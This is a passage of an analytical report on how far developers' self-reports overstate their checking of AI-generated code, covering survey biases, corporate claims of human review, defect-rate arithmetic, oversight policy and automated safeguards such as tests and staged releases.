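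Relying on an AI reviewer is riskier when it is likely to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. If both wrongly treat the late fee as depending on the invoice date, the review will reassure the developer without catching the mistake. A person can guard against this by checking the AI's review, and developers surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) described a need to do so. But this check takes some of the time the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

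## Why self-reports can overstate checking

Ruth may check only some of the AI's changes because she weighs the effort of checking against the risks. She might still tell a survey that she checks them all because she wants to look conscientious, or because she describes the rule she tries to follow instead of what she does. She may also misremember, agree with the survey's statement without much thought, or count a glance as a check.

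METR's trial came closest to testing self-reports about checking AI-written code. It found no sign of a gap between reported and actual checking, though it could have missed a moderate one. Most evidence on errors in self-reports therefore comes from other activities, such as software testing, computer security and hospital hand-washing.

### What "always" can hide

Even a careful developer is unlikely to check every change. Suppose Ruth checks each AI-written change with probability 0.95, regardless of whether she checked the others. The chance that she checks all of 50 changes is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The table shows the chance of checking every change at other rates of checking.

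| Chance of checking each change | Checks all of 10 | Checks all of 50 | Checks all of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Perfect records are more common if the skipped checks come in clusters. If Ruth checks all of her changes in nine months out of ten, and only half of them in the month before a big release, she averages 95% and has nine perfect months.

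Suppose each of the 48% who told Sonar that they always check had made 50 changes, with the same 95% chance of checking each one as Ruth. Only about 8% of that group, or 4% of the whole sample, would have checked every change. Comparing 48% with 4% would suggest a very large gap, even though the group claimed to check 100% of its changes and checked 95%.

Answer scales can force people to round. In *Comparison of Perceived and Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance in Healthcare Workers* (Alshammari, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018), hospital staff could answer "never", "rarely", "every once in a while", "sometimes" or "always". A nurse who cleaned her hands nine times out of ten had to choose between "sometimes", which is too low, and "always", which is too high. Percentages help only if the steps are small. The questionnaire in *Discrepancy between self-reported and observed hand hygiene behavior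 in nurses and physicians* (Watanabe, 2011) used steps of 25 percentage points, so someone at 95% would naturally pick 100%.

### Wanting to look conscientious

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It may lead developers to overstate how much they check AI-generated code, because checking code before passing it on is part of a programmer's professional duty.

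Some of the best evidence from computing concerns software updates. In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared 517,932 records of updates on people's computers with 2,092 survey answers about the same update messages. The researchers showed each respondent one message and asked either when they would install the update or when they would advise a friend to. The median advice to a friend was to update immediately. The median answer from people asked about themselves was within a week, but the median computer in the records took a few weeks.

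Social desirability bias would produce this result. People know what they ought to do, as their advice shows, and they describe themselves as closer to it than they are. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The records came from other people, several years before the survey, and respondents were predicting their behaviour rather than reporting it. Respondents also counted from when they saw the message, while the researchers counted from the day the company released the update, so a fortnight with the computer switched off would count as delay by its owner.

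Hand-washing in hospitals is in some ways a closer match for checking code, because it is a quick, frequent duty that protects other people, and skipping it usually has no visible consequence. *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one’s hand hygiene compliance?* (Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues, 2022) compared what 93 doctors and 225 nurses in six German hospitals said they did with what trained observers saw staff do on ward rounds. Doctors said they disinfected their hands on 93.4% of occasions before a task that has to stay sterile, such as changing a dressing, but observers saw doctors do it on 31.7%. After touching a patient, the figures were much closer, at 87.5% and 75.2%.

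The researchers did not match each person's answers to that person's behaviour, and only about 30% of staff returned the questionnaire. If more careful staff were likelier to respond, that would explain some of the gap. The observers' presence probably narrowed the gap by making staff wash more than usual. *Impact of Direct Observation on Hand Hygiene Compliance* reports that compliance at a dental hospital was 15.6% when staff didn't know they were being watched and 36.0% when they did, although they had also received training in between. A review, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, cites a study in which human observers recorded rates three times as high as an automated system did.

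Professional duty doesn't always lead to overstatement, however. Lamping and colleagues cite a study from Thailand in which the reported rate was 82.4% and the observed rate 23.2%, but also one from three other German hospitals in which the rates were 76.9% and 74.9%.

If developers overstate how much they check AI-generated code in order to look good, they should do so most where an employer requires review and might see the answers. Anonymous surveys should also find lower rates of checking than surveys that ask for names, such as METR's.

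### Describing the rule

When Ruth answers a survey question about how often she reviews AI-generated code, she is unlikely to go through her last 50 changes. She may instead answer with her rule, "I review everything before I commit it". She would then give the same answer even if nobody else were going to read it.

In *Developer Testing in the IDE* (2019), Beller, Gousios and colleagues studied programmers' habits before AI tools were common. They logged the work of 2,443 developers in four code editors over two and a half years, and asked users of three of the editors about their testing. Developers thought they spent about half their time on tests, but the logs showed about a quarter.

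The developers may have been repeating a rule of thumb. Beller and colleagues quote a famous claim from *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, that testing takes half of development time. Developers also gave their estimates when they registered a project with the researchers, so some were probably describing how much they planned to test. Users of Eclipse, the editor with most of the data, tended to overestimate their testing by 17 percentage points, but a smaller group tended to underestimate it.

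The mismatch was even larger for test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a test first and then the code that has to pass it. Developers claimed to use this method in 574 projects, but the researchers found it in 47 of them. Many programmers regard it as good practice, so some of the claims may have reflected what developers thought they should do rather than what they did.

Some of that mismatch could come from incomplete logs. The researchers found tests in only 43% of the projects whose developers said they had tests of a common kind. When they limited the analysis to people with at least 88 logged work sessions, the share rose to 73%. Many claims that looked false may therefore have been true, but the logs were too short to show the tests. A researcher who logs Ruth's editor for a week could likewise miss checking that she does.

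The German hospital figures also suggest that people report the rule rather than what they do. Doctors estimated their compliance for sterile tasks at 93.4%, one of their highest estimates, but observers measured it at 31.7%, the lowest rate for any situation. Lamping and colleagues suggest instead that people who don't know their true rate for a difficult task guess something closer to their average. That could explain an estimate well above 31.7%, but the doctors' estimate for sterile tasks was also higher than the 87.2% they gave for their compliance overall. They may have been answering according to how much the rule matters.

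If developers also answer with the rule they try to follow instead of what they do, they will overstate their checking most for changes to payments or security, where everyone agrees that someone must read the code. Asking about each type of change separately may not help much, because people can have a rule for each situation too. When Lamping and colleagues replaced one general question with five about particular situations, the doctors' overall figure fell only from 87.2% to 84.1%, and the nurses' figure barely changed.

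### Remembering small, frequent acts

Developers may also misreport how often they check AI-generated code because checks are hard to remember. A developer might look at dozens of AI suggestions in a day, some for two seconds while thinking about something else. If a survey asks how often she checked them over the past three months, she has to guess.

Phone use is a good test of this kind of memory because people have no professional duty to use their phones a lot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both people's own reports of their digital media use and logs of it. Across 44 studies, the correlation was 0.38, so differences in what people reported accounted for only about 14% of the differences in what they did.

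The self-reports were noisy, with errors in both directions. Average reported use and average logged use were within 5% of each other in only three of 49 comparisons. People overstated their use in 23 and understated it in the other 23. Overall, reported use was 1.21 times logged use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so Parry and colleagues could not conclude that people generally overstate their use.

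Random error can look like overstatement when the answer is a percentage. A developer who checks 10% of her changes can underestimate that figure by at most 10 percentage points, but she can overestimate it by up to 90. One who checks 95% has more room to underestimate than to overestimate. Poor memory alone would therefore tend to make developers who check little overstate their checking and those who check most of their changes understate it.

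Some actions are easier to report than others. In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017), Wash and colleagues recorded what 122 people did on their computers for six weeks and surveyed them about it. Answers correlated with behaviour for only a relatively small number of security habits, mostly ones that involve a specific, regular action. Running a test suite or approving a pull request is that kind of action, but reading a suggestion before accepting it is much less so. Developers' answers may therefore be more reliable about the tests they run than about how much they read. Even then, a correlation shows only that people who report more tend to do more, and everyone could still be overstating by the same amount.

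Alshammari and colleagues found no significant correlation between how doctors and nurses rated their own hand-washing and how often they were seen to wash. The researchers observed staff at three Saudi healthcare facilities, where doctors followed hand-washing rules 27% of the time and nurses 29%, and had about 50 of the same people rate their own habits. But they watched some staff with as few as three patients, too few to reliably tell a careful nurse from a careless one, so the correlation might have been weak even if everyone had answered accurately.

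### Agreeing too easily

Some survey respondents agree with any statement they are shown, especially if they are in a hurry. Sonar's statement about always checking is easy to agree with, and someone who disagrees may feel they have to explain why.

Redmiles and colleagues found signs that people rushed through their survey. Respondents who said they would put off an update because of the restart or the time involved were no more likely than others to have seen a message that mentioned a restart. The researchers suspect that some people picked the first acceptable answer without reading closely. Such inattention makes automatic agreement more likely but doesn't prove that it happened.

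Only 29% of Sonar's respondents agreed, completely or somewhat, that AI code is functionally correct, so most of them did not agree with every statement. If some agreed automatically, both that figure and the 75% who said they always check are too high.

Some survey respondents may agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers could test for this by showing a random half of respondents "I always check AI-generated code before committing it" and the other half "I sometimes commit AI-generated code without checking it". If 75% of the first half and 40% of the second agreed, the shares would add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people would probably agree with both statements if they saw both.

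### Counting a glance as a check

Ruth and a researcher can also disagree about what counts as a check. If she runs the late-fee change without reading it, she may honestly say that she checked it, while a researcher looking for signs of reading will record that she didn't. Three of the developers Huang and colleagues watched were in roughly this position.

The same thing happens when hospital staff clean their hands. Alshammari and colleagues saw a few staff dry off the alcohol with a tissue instead of letting it work, and others use alcohol wipes in a way the protocol didn't allow. These people could truthfully have said they had cleaned their hands, but they hadn't followed the rules.

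Records can also be too narrow. Beller's team logged only activity inside the code editor, so someone who ran tests from a separate command window, or tried out the program by hand, would seem to have exaggerated. If differences in definition cause most of a reporting gap, the gap should shrink when the survey spells out what counts as a check and the researchers look for exactly that.

### What carries over to AI-generated code

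| Source | Activity | Same people questioned and recorded? | Answers | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Working on tests | Yes | About half of their time | About a quarter | Overstatement on the whole, the reverse in a smaller group |
| Redmiles and colleagues | Installing updates | No | Within a week | Within a few weeks | Overstatement, but of intentions |
| Lamping and colleagues | Disinfecting hands before a sterile task (doctors) | No | 93.4% | 31.7% | Large overstatement |
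| Alshammari and colleagues | Washing hands | Yes | Ratings from "never" to "always" | 27% to 29% | No significant correlation |
| Wash and colleagues | Security habits | Yes | Survey answers | Six weeks of logs | Correlation for only a few habits |
| Parry and colleagues | Using phones and other media | Yes | 1.21 times the logs | Logged use | Noise, with no clear overstatement |

Beller's study is the most relevant because it covers programmers working on their ordinary projects and a task that their profession values. Still, it doesn't justify halving Sonar's 48%, because that figure is a share of people, while Beller and colleagues measured a share of working time. A developer could check every change in a small part of her day.

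The hospital studies show how much people can overstate their compliance with a frequent duty when skipping it rarely has visible consequences. Developers may get more reminders to check than doctors, who have to remember to clean their hands. The diff is often already on a developer's screen, and many projects run tests automatically. But other people can't see whether a developer really read the diff, as they can when a doctor cleans her hands.

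Installing an update is one decision in response to one message, so it resembles approving an agent's action more than reading its code. The studies of media use are the most helpful for judging how memory affects self-reports. People's answers in those studies were inaccurate, but some were too high and others too low. Memory alone is therefore unlikely to make developers as a group overstate their checking by much, unless most of them check very little.

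### Admissions, and distrust that may be exaggerated

The wish to look professional could also affect answers about trust. Programmers are supposed to be sceptical of untested code, so they may worry about sounding naive if they tell a survey that AI-generated code is correct. If so, some of the distrust they report expresses professional values, and developers who skip checks may trust the tools more than they say. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the methods for testing answers about checking would also work for trust.

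Exaggerated distrust would change the attitude gap between distrust and reported checking, which is 23 points on the fairest reading of Sonar's survey. If only the distrust figure were ten points too high, the true gap would be 13 points. If the checking figure were also ten points too high, the gap would still be 23 points. Exaggerated distrust would not affect the reporting gap, which depends only on the answers about checking.

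Many developers also admit to checking less than they should, despite any pressure they felt to look careful. They include some who answered Wu's and Sonar's surveys. In a quarter of the answers to the survey in METR's trial, developers didn't claim to read every line, even though they were asked for their names.

Developers who admit to skipping checks are usually more believable than those who say they do them, because most people have little to gain from inventing a lapse. The true share who skip checks is therefore probably at least as high as the share who admit it. Admissions are less reliable when people are describing their team, as in TestMu's survey, because it is easier to admit to colleagues' lapses than to one's own. Some developers may also exaggerate their lapses to make a point about their workload.

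### Survey designs that would separate the causes

The simplest improvement is to ask about one recent event. A survey could include the question "Think of the last AI-written change you committed. What did you do with it before committing?" Respondents would tick what applied, from reading every line to nothing. They wouldn't have to average over months or decide what "always" means. If 1,000 developers who each check 95% of their changes answered truthfully, about 950 would say they had checked the last one, but only about 80 would say they had checked all of their last 50.

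This question has its own bias, because each developer counts once no matter how much AI-generated code they commit. If the heaviest users check least, the survey will overstate the share of changes that developers check. Researchers can correct for this by also asking how many AI-written changes each developer committed that week and giving heavier users more weight.

Surveys can also ask about colleagues, so that respondents have less reason to protect their own image. When Redmiles and colleagues asked what people would advise a friend to do, the answers moved further from the records, because people advise what they think is right. A survey on checking should therefore ask what colleagues do, not what respondents would advise. Even then, respondents may not know how closely their colleagues read diffs, and may think they are more careful than their colleagues are.

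A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without asking anyone to admit it directly. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I used a debugger last week", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I committed AI-generated code last week without reading it". If the first group averages 2.1 true statements and the second 2.5, the difference suggests that 40% had committed unread code. If only 25% admit to it when asked directly, the gap suggests that another 15% did it but would rather not say so.

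Redmiles and colleagues suggest list experiments to reduce bias in security surveys, but they didn't try one. The harmless statements listed alongside the sensitive one add noise. With as many respondents as Sonar had, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, an estimate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. A difference of 15 points from the direct answer would be barely detectable. The method also doesn't correct for poor memory or loose definitions, because people still have to recall what they did and decide whether it counts.

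Changing one feature of a survey at a time, with respondents assigned to the versions at random, would show which causes matter most.

| Change to the survey | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Promise anonymity to half of the respondents, or use a list experiment | Wanting to look conscientious |
| Ask about the last change instead of usual habits | Describing a rule, or poor memory |
| Ask on the same day instead of weeks later | Poor memory |
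| Give half of the respondents the opposite statement | Agreeing too easily |
| Spell out what counts as a check | Counting a glance or a passing test |
| Ask how many of the last 20 changes, instead of "always" | Rounding up to "always" |

A lower figure may not be more accurate, so researchers also need to match each developer's answers to a log, with the developer's consent. On a Friday, for example, they could ask developers how many of that week's AI-written changes they had read before committing, then compare each answer with the editor's record of which changes the person had opened and for how long. If the errors went in both directions, poor memory would be the most likely cause. If nearly all the errors overstated checking, and anonymity made no difference, the developers were probably describing their usual rule for checking code rather than what they did that week.

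If the log shows that Ruth never opened a change she says she read, she is wrong, unless she read it in another program. She may be right if she had it open for six minutes, but the log can't show whether she read it. Developers who agree to be monitored may also be the ones with the least to hide, so the gap between reported and actual checking could be larger among everyone else.

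## What the gap means for claims of human oversight

Companies that write or sell software often reassure people that engineers review AI-generated code. This claim may rest on a company rule, repository approvals, or survey answers. None of these reliably shows how closely anyone reads the code, so the claim can be accurate and still mislead people about how likely a reviewer is to catch a serious mistake.

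### What companies say about human review

In early 2026, LeadDev surveyed engineers about how their organisations release software, in partnership with the software company Harness. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) reports that "57% of organizations require 100% manual human review of all AI-generated code". Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) reports that the 57% "still use" human review for every line, which describes what organisations do rather than what they require. The two companies also describe the respondents differently, LeadDev as 400 engineers and Harness as 500 engineering leaders.

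LeadDev's wording is safer, because a respondent is more likely to know the organisation's rule than whether colleagues follow it. The survey team seems to have had doubts about this, since *The State of AI-Driven Software Releases 2026* (Carey, 2026) advertises a chapter on the "guardrail gap" between the safeguards organisations say they have and the ones actually in place.

LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents whose organisations require full manual review of AI-generated code spend more time on code review than before, compared with 29% of all respondents. Some of the other 62% may be skimming code they are required to read line by line. But if a team already read all its human-written code, and AI now writes some of that code instead, the team has no more to read. Among respondents who could estimate how much of their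 organisation's new code involved AI, 52% put it at a quarter or less.

Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of new code at Google "is now AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. In October 2024, he had put the AI-generated share at more than a quarter (Fortune, 2024). He was writing in 2026 for Google's cloud customers, who can buy the company's AI tools, and he did not define "AI-generated" or "approved". "Approved" could mean that a developer accepted a suggestion with a keystroke or that a colleague signed off on the finished change.

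Press coverage made the claim stronger. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* describes the code as "reviewed by human developers". Google's engineers may well review it, but Pichai's sentence would be true even if many of them clicked a button without reading the code.

His figures do show that engineers have much more AI-generated code to approve, because its share of Google's new code has risen from half in autumn 2025 to three quarters. If Google still produces the same total amount of new code, the amount generated by AI has grown by half. If engineers still write as much by hand as they did then, the total has doubled and the amount generated by AI has tripled.

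Anthropic has published more detail than Google. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, measured by lines that reach production. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, with Claude doing much of the writing and the engineer "directing and reviewing". Anthropic also acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck.

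An engineer who spent an hour a day reading other people's changes in 2024 would need the whole working day to read eight times as much code at the same pace. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, and some of the lines are in files that a program generates and nobody needs to read. Even so, engineers would have to spend far more time reviewing, read much faster, or leave some of the reading to AI.

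Anthropic made a more formal claim in its February 2026 risk report: "Code is reviewed by humans before being integrated in shared Anthropic codebases." The next lines limit this claim to some research code and "the large majority" of the nontrivial code that goes directly into developing models or running infrastructure. According to another appendix, most Claude Code users at the company approve code changes automatically while the agent works, although employees often skim or read what it has written.

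The two passages are compatible, because a developer can let the agent edit files freely and still have a colleague review the result before it is merged. Neither includes details on how thorough that review is. Osmani reports that only 16% of Anthropic's pull requests got a substantive review before the company introduced its AI reviewer. If people were reviewing most changes, many of those reviews must not have met whatever standard Anthropic used for "substantive".

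The February wording may also be out of date. Anthropic has since published another risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing it, that Claude now writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's production codebases. A statement about human review should therefore include a date, especially at a company where the amount of code is growing this fast.

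### Rules, approvals, reading and detection

"People review our AI-written code" can mean that a rule requires a review, that someone approved the change, that someone read the code, or that they read it closely enough to catch a serious fault. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requires review | The written policy, the repository settings that enforce it, and a list of exemptions | Whether people follow the rule where the settings don't force them to |
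| A person approved the change | Approval records for all merged changes, including who or what approved each one and whether the code changed afterwards | Whether the person read the code |
| A person read the code | A log of which files reviewers opened and for how long, and questions to a sample of reviewers about what the code does | Whether they would have noticed a fault |
| The reading would have caught a serious fault | The share of realistic planted faults that reviewers find during ordinary work | Whether they would do as well with a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant |

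LeadDev's 57% refers to a rule, and Google's 75% refers to approval. Anthropic's phrase "reviewed by humans" suggests that people read the code, but the risk report gives no figures on how long they spend reading or how many faults they find.

A company can enforce a rule that someone must approve each code change much more easily than a rule that someone must read it. Suppose Ruth's employer sets up its repository so that nobody can merge a change to the billing program without a colleague's approval. Tom opens her late-fee change, sees that the tests have passed and approves it within ten seconds. The platform has enforced the rule, and an auditor would find Tom's name and the time of his approval. If the program then charges a late fee to every customer whose payment fell due on a holiday, the company can look up who approved the change, but the approval did nothing to prevent the mistake.

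Tom's approval would look the same if he had spent half an hour on the code. The approval rate can even rise as reviews get less thorough, because a hurried reviewer finds fewer reasons to send changes back.

A survey could ask Tom whether he read the change, which a record of approvals can't show. But his answer would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and an answer from his manager would be even less reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises a similar problem in a different part of Anthropic's risk report, which covers AI automating research. It points to research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers (ones that match the facts on average) from surveys of this kind. The same caution applies to code review.

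Surveys are even less useful for measuring what share of defects reviewers catch, because reviewers don't know what they have missed. A reviewer who finds six defects in a month can report those six, but can't say whether there were seven or 60. A reviewer who misses nearly everything may feel more successful than one who finds a lot, since little seems to be wrong with the code.

Planting faults avoids this problem because the researcher knows how many there are. Anthropic's test of permission prompts worked this way, and a software company could do the same with code. Someone outside the team would plant and record realistic faults in a few ordinary changes, and block those changes from release until the faults were gone.

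The company would need to plant a fair number of faults. If reviewers found 12 out of 20, their estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. If they found 60 out of 100, the interval would still run from about 50% to 69%. The test may also overstate the detection rate, because reviewers who know about it may read more closely than usual, and faults that are easy to invent may be easier to spot than real ones.

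### How many defects get through

Suppose a company merges 1,000 AI-written changes, and 50 of them are defective. Let s be the share of changes that somebody checks, and d the chance that a check finds a defect that is there. If the defective changes are as likely as any others to be checked, the number that get through is

50 × (1 − s × d)

With a detection rate of 60%, checking 95% of the changes would let 50 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.6) = 21.5 defects through on average, and checking half would let 35 through. So if the developers said in a survey that they check 95% of changes but checked only 50%, the company would have an average of 13.5 more defects than it expected.

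The detection rate matters as much as the share of changes checked, but surveys rarely cover it and could not easily measure it.

| Share of changes checked | Defects that get through if a check finds 20% | If it finds 60% | If it finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 35 | 27.5 |
| 95% | 40.5 | 21.5 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 40 | 20 | 5 |

If two teams each have 50 defects spread evenly across their AI-generated changes, a team that glances at every change and finds 20% of the defects misses 40. A team that checks only half of its changes but finds 60% of the defects in them misses 35. The first team could truthfully say that it always checks AI-generated code, even though it misses more defects. A strict rule on checking could even backfire if it made reviewers rush. A team that checks 95% of its changes would miss more defects than the second team if it found less than about 32% of the defects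 in the changes it checked.

Which changes people skip also matters. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 changes are risky and contain 30 of the 50 defects, while the other 800 contain 20. The company checks 500 changes and finds 60% of the defects in them.

| Which 500 changes people check | Defects in the checked changes | Defects found | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 risky ones and 300 others | 37.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
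| 500 at random | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| None of the risky ones | 12.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 |

All three versions of the company check 50% of their changes. Developers may end up close to the last row without being reckless, because risky changes are often long, urgent or in unfamiliar code, which makes them harder to check. Checking a large share of changes doesn't rule this out. If a company checks 950 of its 1,000 changes and the 50 it skips are the 50 defective ones, its checks will find no defects.

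Growth in output can let more defects through, just as careless review can. Suppose the company doubles its output to 2,000 changes, 100 of them defective, while its reviewers still check 950. If they still find 60% of the defects in what they check, 71.5 defects get through instead of 21.5.

The share of defective changes could also rise. LeadDev cites a CodeRabbit study of 470 open-source pull requests, which found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-written requests and 6.45 in human-written ones. Many of these issues are probably minor, and CodeRabbit has an interest in finding them because it sells AI review. But if the same ratio held for defective changes, a rate of 50 per 1,000 human-written changes would mean about 84 per 1,000 AI-written ones. Even if reviewers checked 95% of the AI-written changes, about 36 defects would get through, roughly as many as if people had written the code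 and reviewers had checked half of it.

In these examples, all defects count equally. A company that wants to know how well its reviewers protect customers should separately measure how often they catch serious defects.

### When policies rely on human oversight

Governments have also relied on people to catch the mistakes of automated systems, and legal scholars were studying this before coding agents existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms, such as those that help officials decide about bail or benefits. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they tend to defer to an algorithm's mistakes and override its correct outputs. He also argues that the policies make it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm, because an agency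 can point to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for a system they had little power to correct.

Ruth's employer could do the same with Tom by expecting him to approve 40 AI-written changes a day and holding him responsible for every mistake in them. The company would appear to have human oversight, but in practice it would have someone to blame. His approval may also reassure the company enough that it doesn't pay for better tests.

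Green's first criticism is less damaging for code than for many government decisions. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score can't run the case again to check the score, but Tom can run the billing program with a holiday due date and see what it charges. People also find some bugs in AI-written code when they look for them, as the participants in Tang's laboratory study did. But none of this helps if Tom never runs the program, and a company can't assume he would find the fault just because he could.

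Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to open that evidence to public scrutiny. A software company could meet the first requirement by testing its reviewers with planted faults before it promises customers that human review will protect them. Publishing the results would let outsiders judge the promise, though most companies would probably be reluctant to reveal how many faults their reviewers miss.

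Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces.

Article 14 doesn't apply to AI coding tools in general. The Act reserves the high-risk category for certain uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and for AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. If Ruth used a coding agent to build an AI system that ranks job applicants, her company would have to design that system so that recruiters could oversee it. The article would not require anyone to read the agent's code, though other parts of the Act would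 require testing and quality management.

These duties haven't started yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, Article 14 won't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A recruiter who understands automation bias can still accept a bad ranking at the end of a long day, just as Tom can approve the late-fee change despite knowing that AI makes mistakes. The word "effectively" gives regulators some room to ask for proof that oversight works, but the article doesn't specify how to measure it.

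### Relying on tests and staged releases instead

Many engineers would reply that this attention to reading code is misplaced. Customers want a billing program to charge the right fee and don't care whether a person read the code. If automated checks prevent as many mistakes as careful reading would, a company can reasonably stop reading every line, as Sumner did with most of Bun.

Several people in LeadDev's coverage make versions of this argument. Pete Hodgson of Tribe AI expects companies to run more automated tools before the code reaches a reviewer, so that the agent can correct its own mistakes. Charity Majors, chief technology officer of the monitoring company Honeycomb, argues that developers increasingly find out whether code works by watching how it behaves in use. Others recommend that people review the plan and the acceptance criteria (what the finished code must do) before the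 agent starts, instead of reading the code afterwards.

Anthropic's risk report describes a check that doesn't depend on a reader's attention. If two computers on its network shouldn't be able to exchange data, an automatic test confirms that new infrastructure code hasn't made it possible. A person may have stopped looking closely by the thousandth change. The test runs the same way every time, but it only enforces rules that someone thought to write down.

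AI reviewers can look for a wider range of mistakes. Anthropic now has one read proposed changes before they merge. When the company tried it on past code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement, though about two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic ran the test on its own product and doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. If there were many, developers might start to ignore it.

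A staged release limits the damage from any remaining faults. The company gives a new version to a small group of customers first, watches for problems, and withdraws it if something goes wrong.

Together, these checks could catch more defects than human reading alone. Suppose tests stop 60% of the 50 defects in the earlier example, an AI reviewer finds a third of the rest, and a staged release reveals half of what is left. The number of defects falls from 50 to 20, then to about 13, then to about seven, compared with 21.5 when people check 95% of the changes with no other safeguards.

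That calculation assumes that each check has a fair chance of finding what the others missed. Some mistakes can get past all of them. If the agent misunderstood what Ruth wanted, its tests and the AI reviewer may repeat the mistake, and the monitoring will show a program that runs without errors. Suppose ten of the 50 defects come from such misunderstandings and the checks work as before on the other 40. About 15 defects would then reach customers, including all ten from misunderstandings. Someone who knows what the program is supposed to do has to look at the plan, the tests or the results to catch these, even if nobody reads the code.

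Staged releases also work badly for problems that are rare or invisible. If Ruth's company tries the late-fee change on 1% of its customers during a week without a public holiday, no payment will fall due on a holiday, so a mistake in the new rule won't show up. A security hole may cause no visible trouble for months, until somebody exploits it. The first customers also still get the faulty version, which may be acceptable for a misplaced button but not for software that controls a medical device.

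A company that relies on these methods should describe them and not call the result human review. Ruth's employer, for example, could publish this statement: "A person must read and approve every change to fees or payments. Tests and an AI reviewer check all other changes, and 1% of customers receive them a week before everyone else. Last quarter we planted 100 faults, and our checks stopped 84 of them." Customers could then ask what kinds of fault the other 16 were, and whether any would have affected their bills. The company would still need evidence that someone reads every change to fees or payments, because Tom's name on an approval doesn't show that he read the change.
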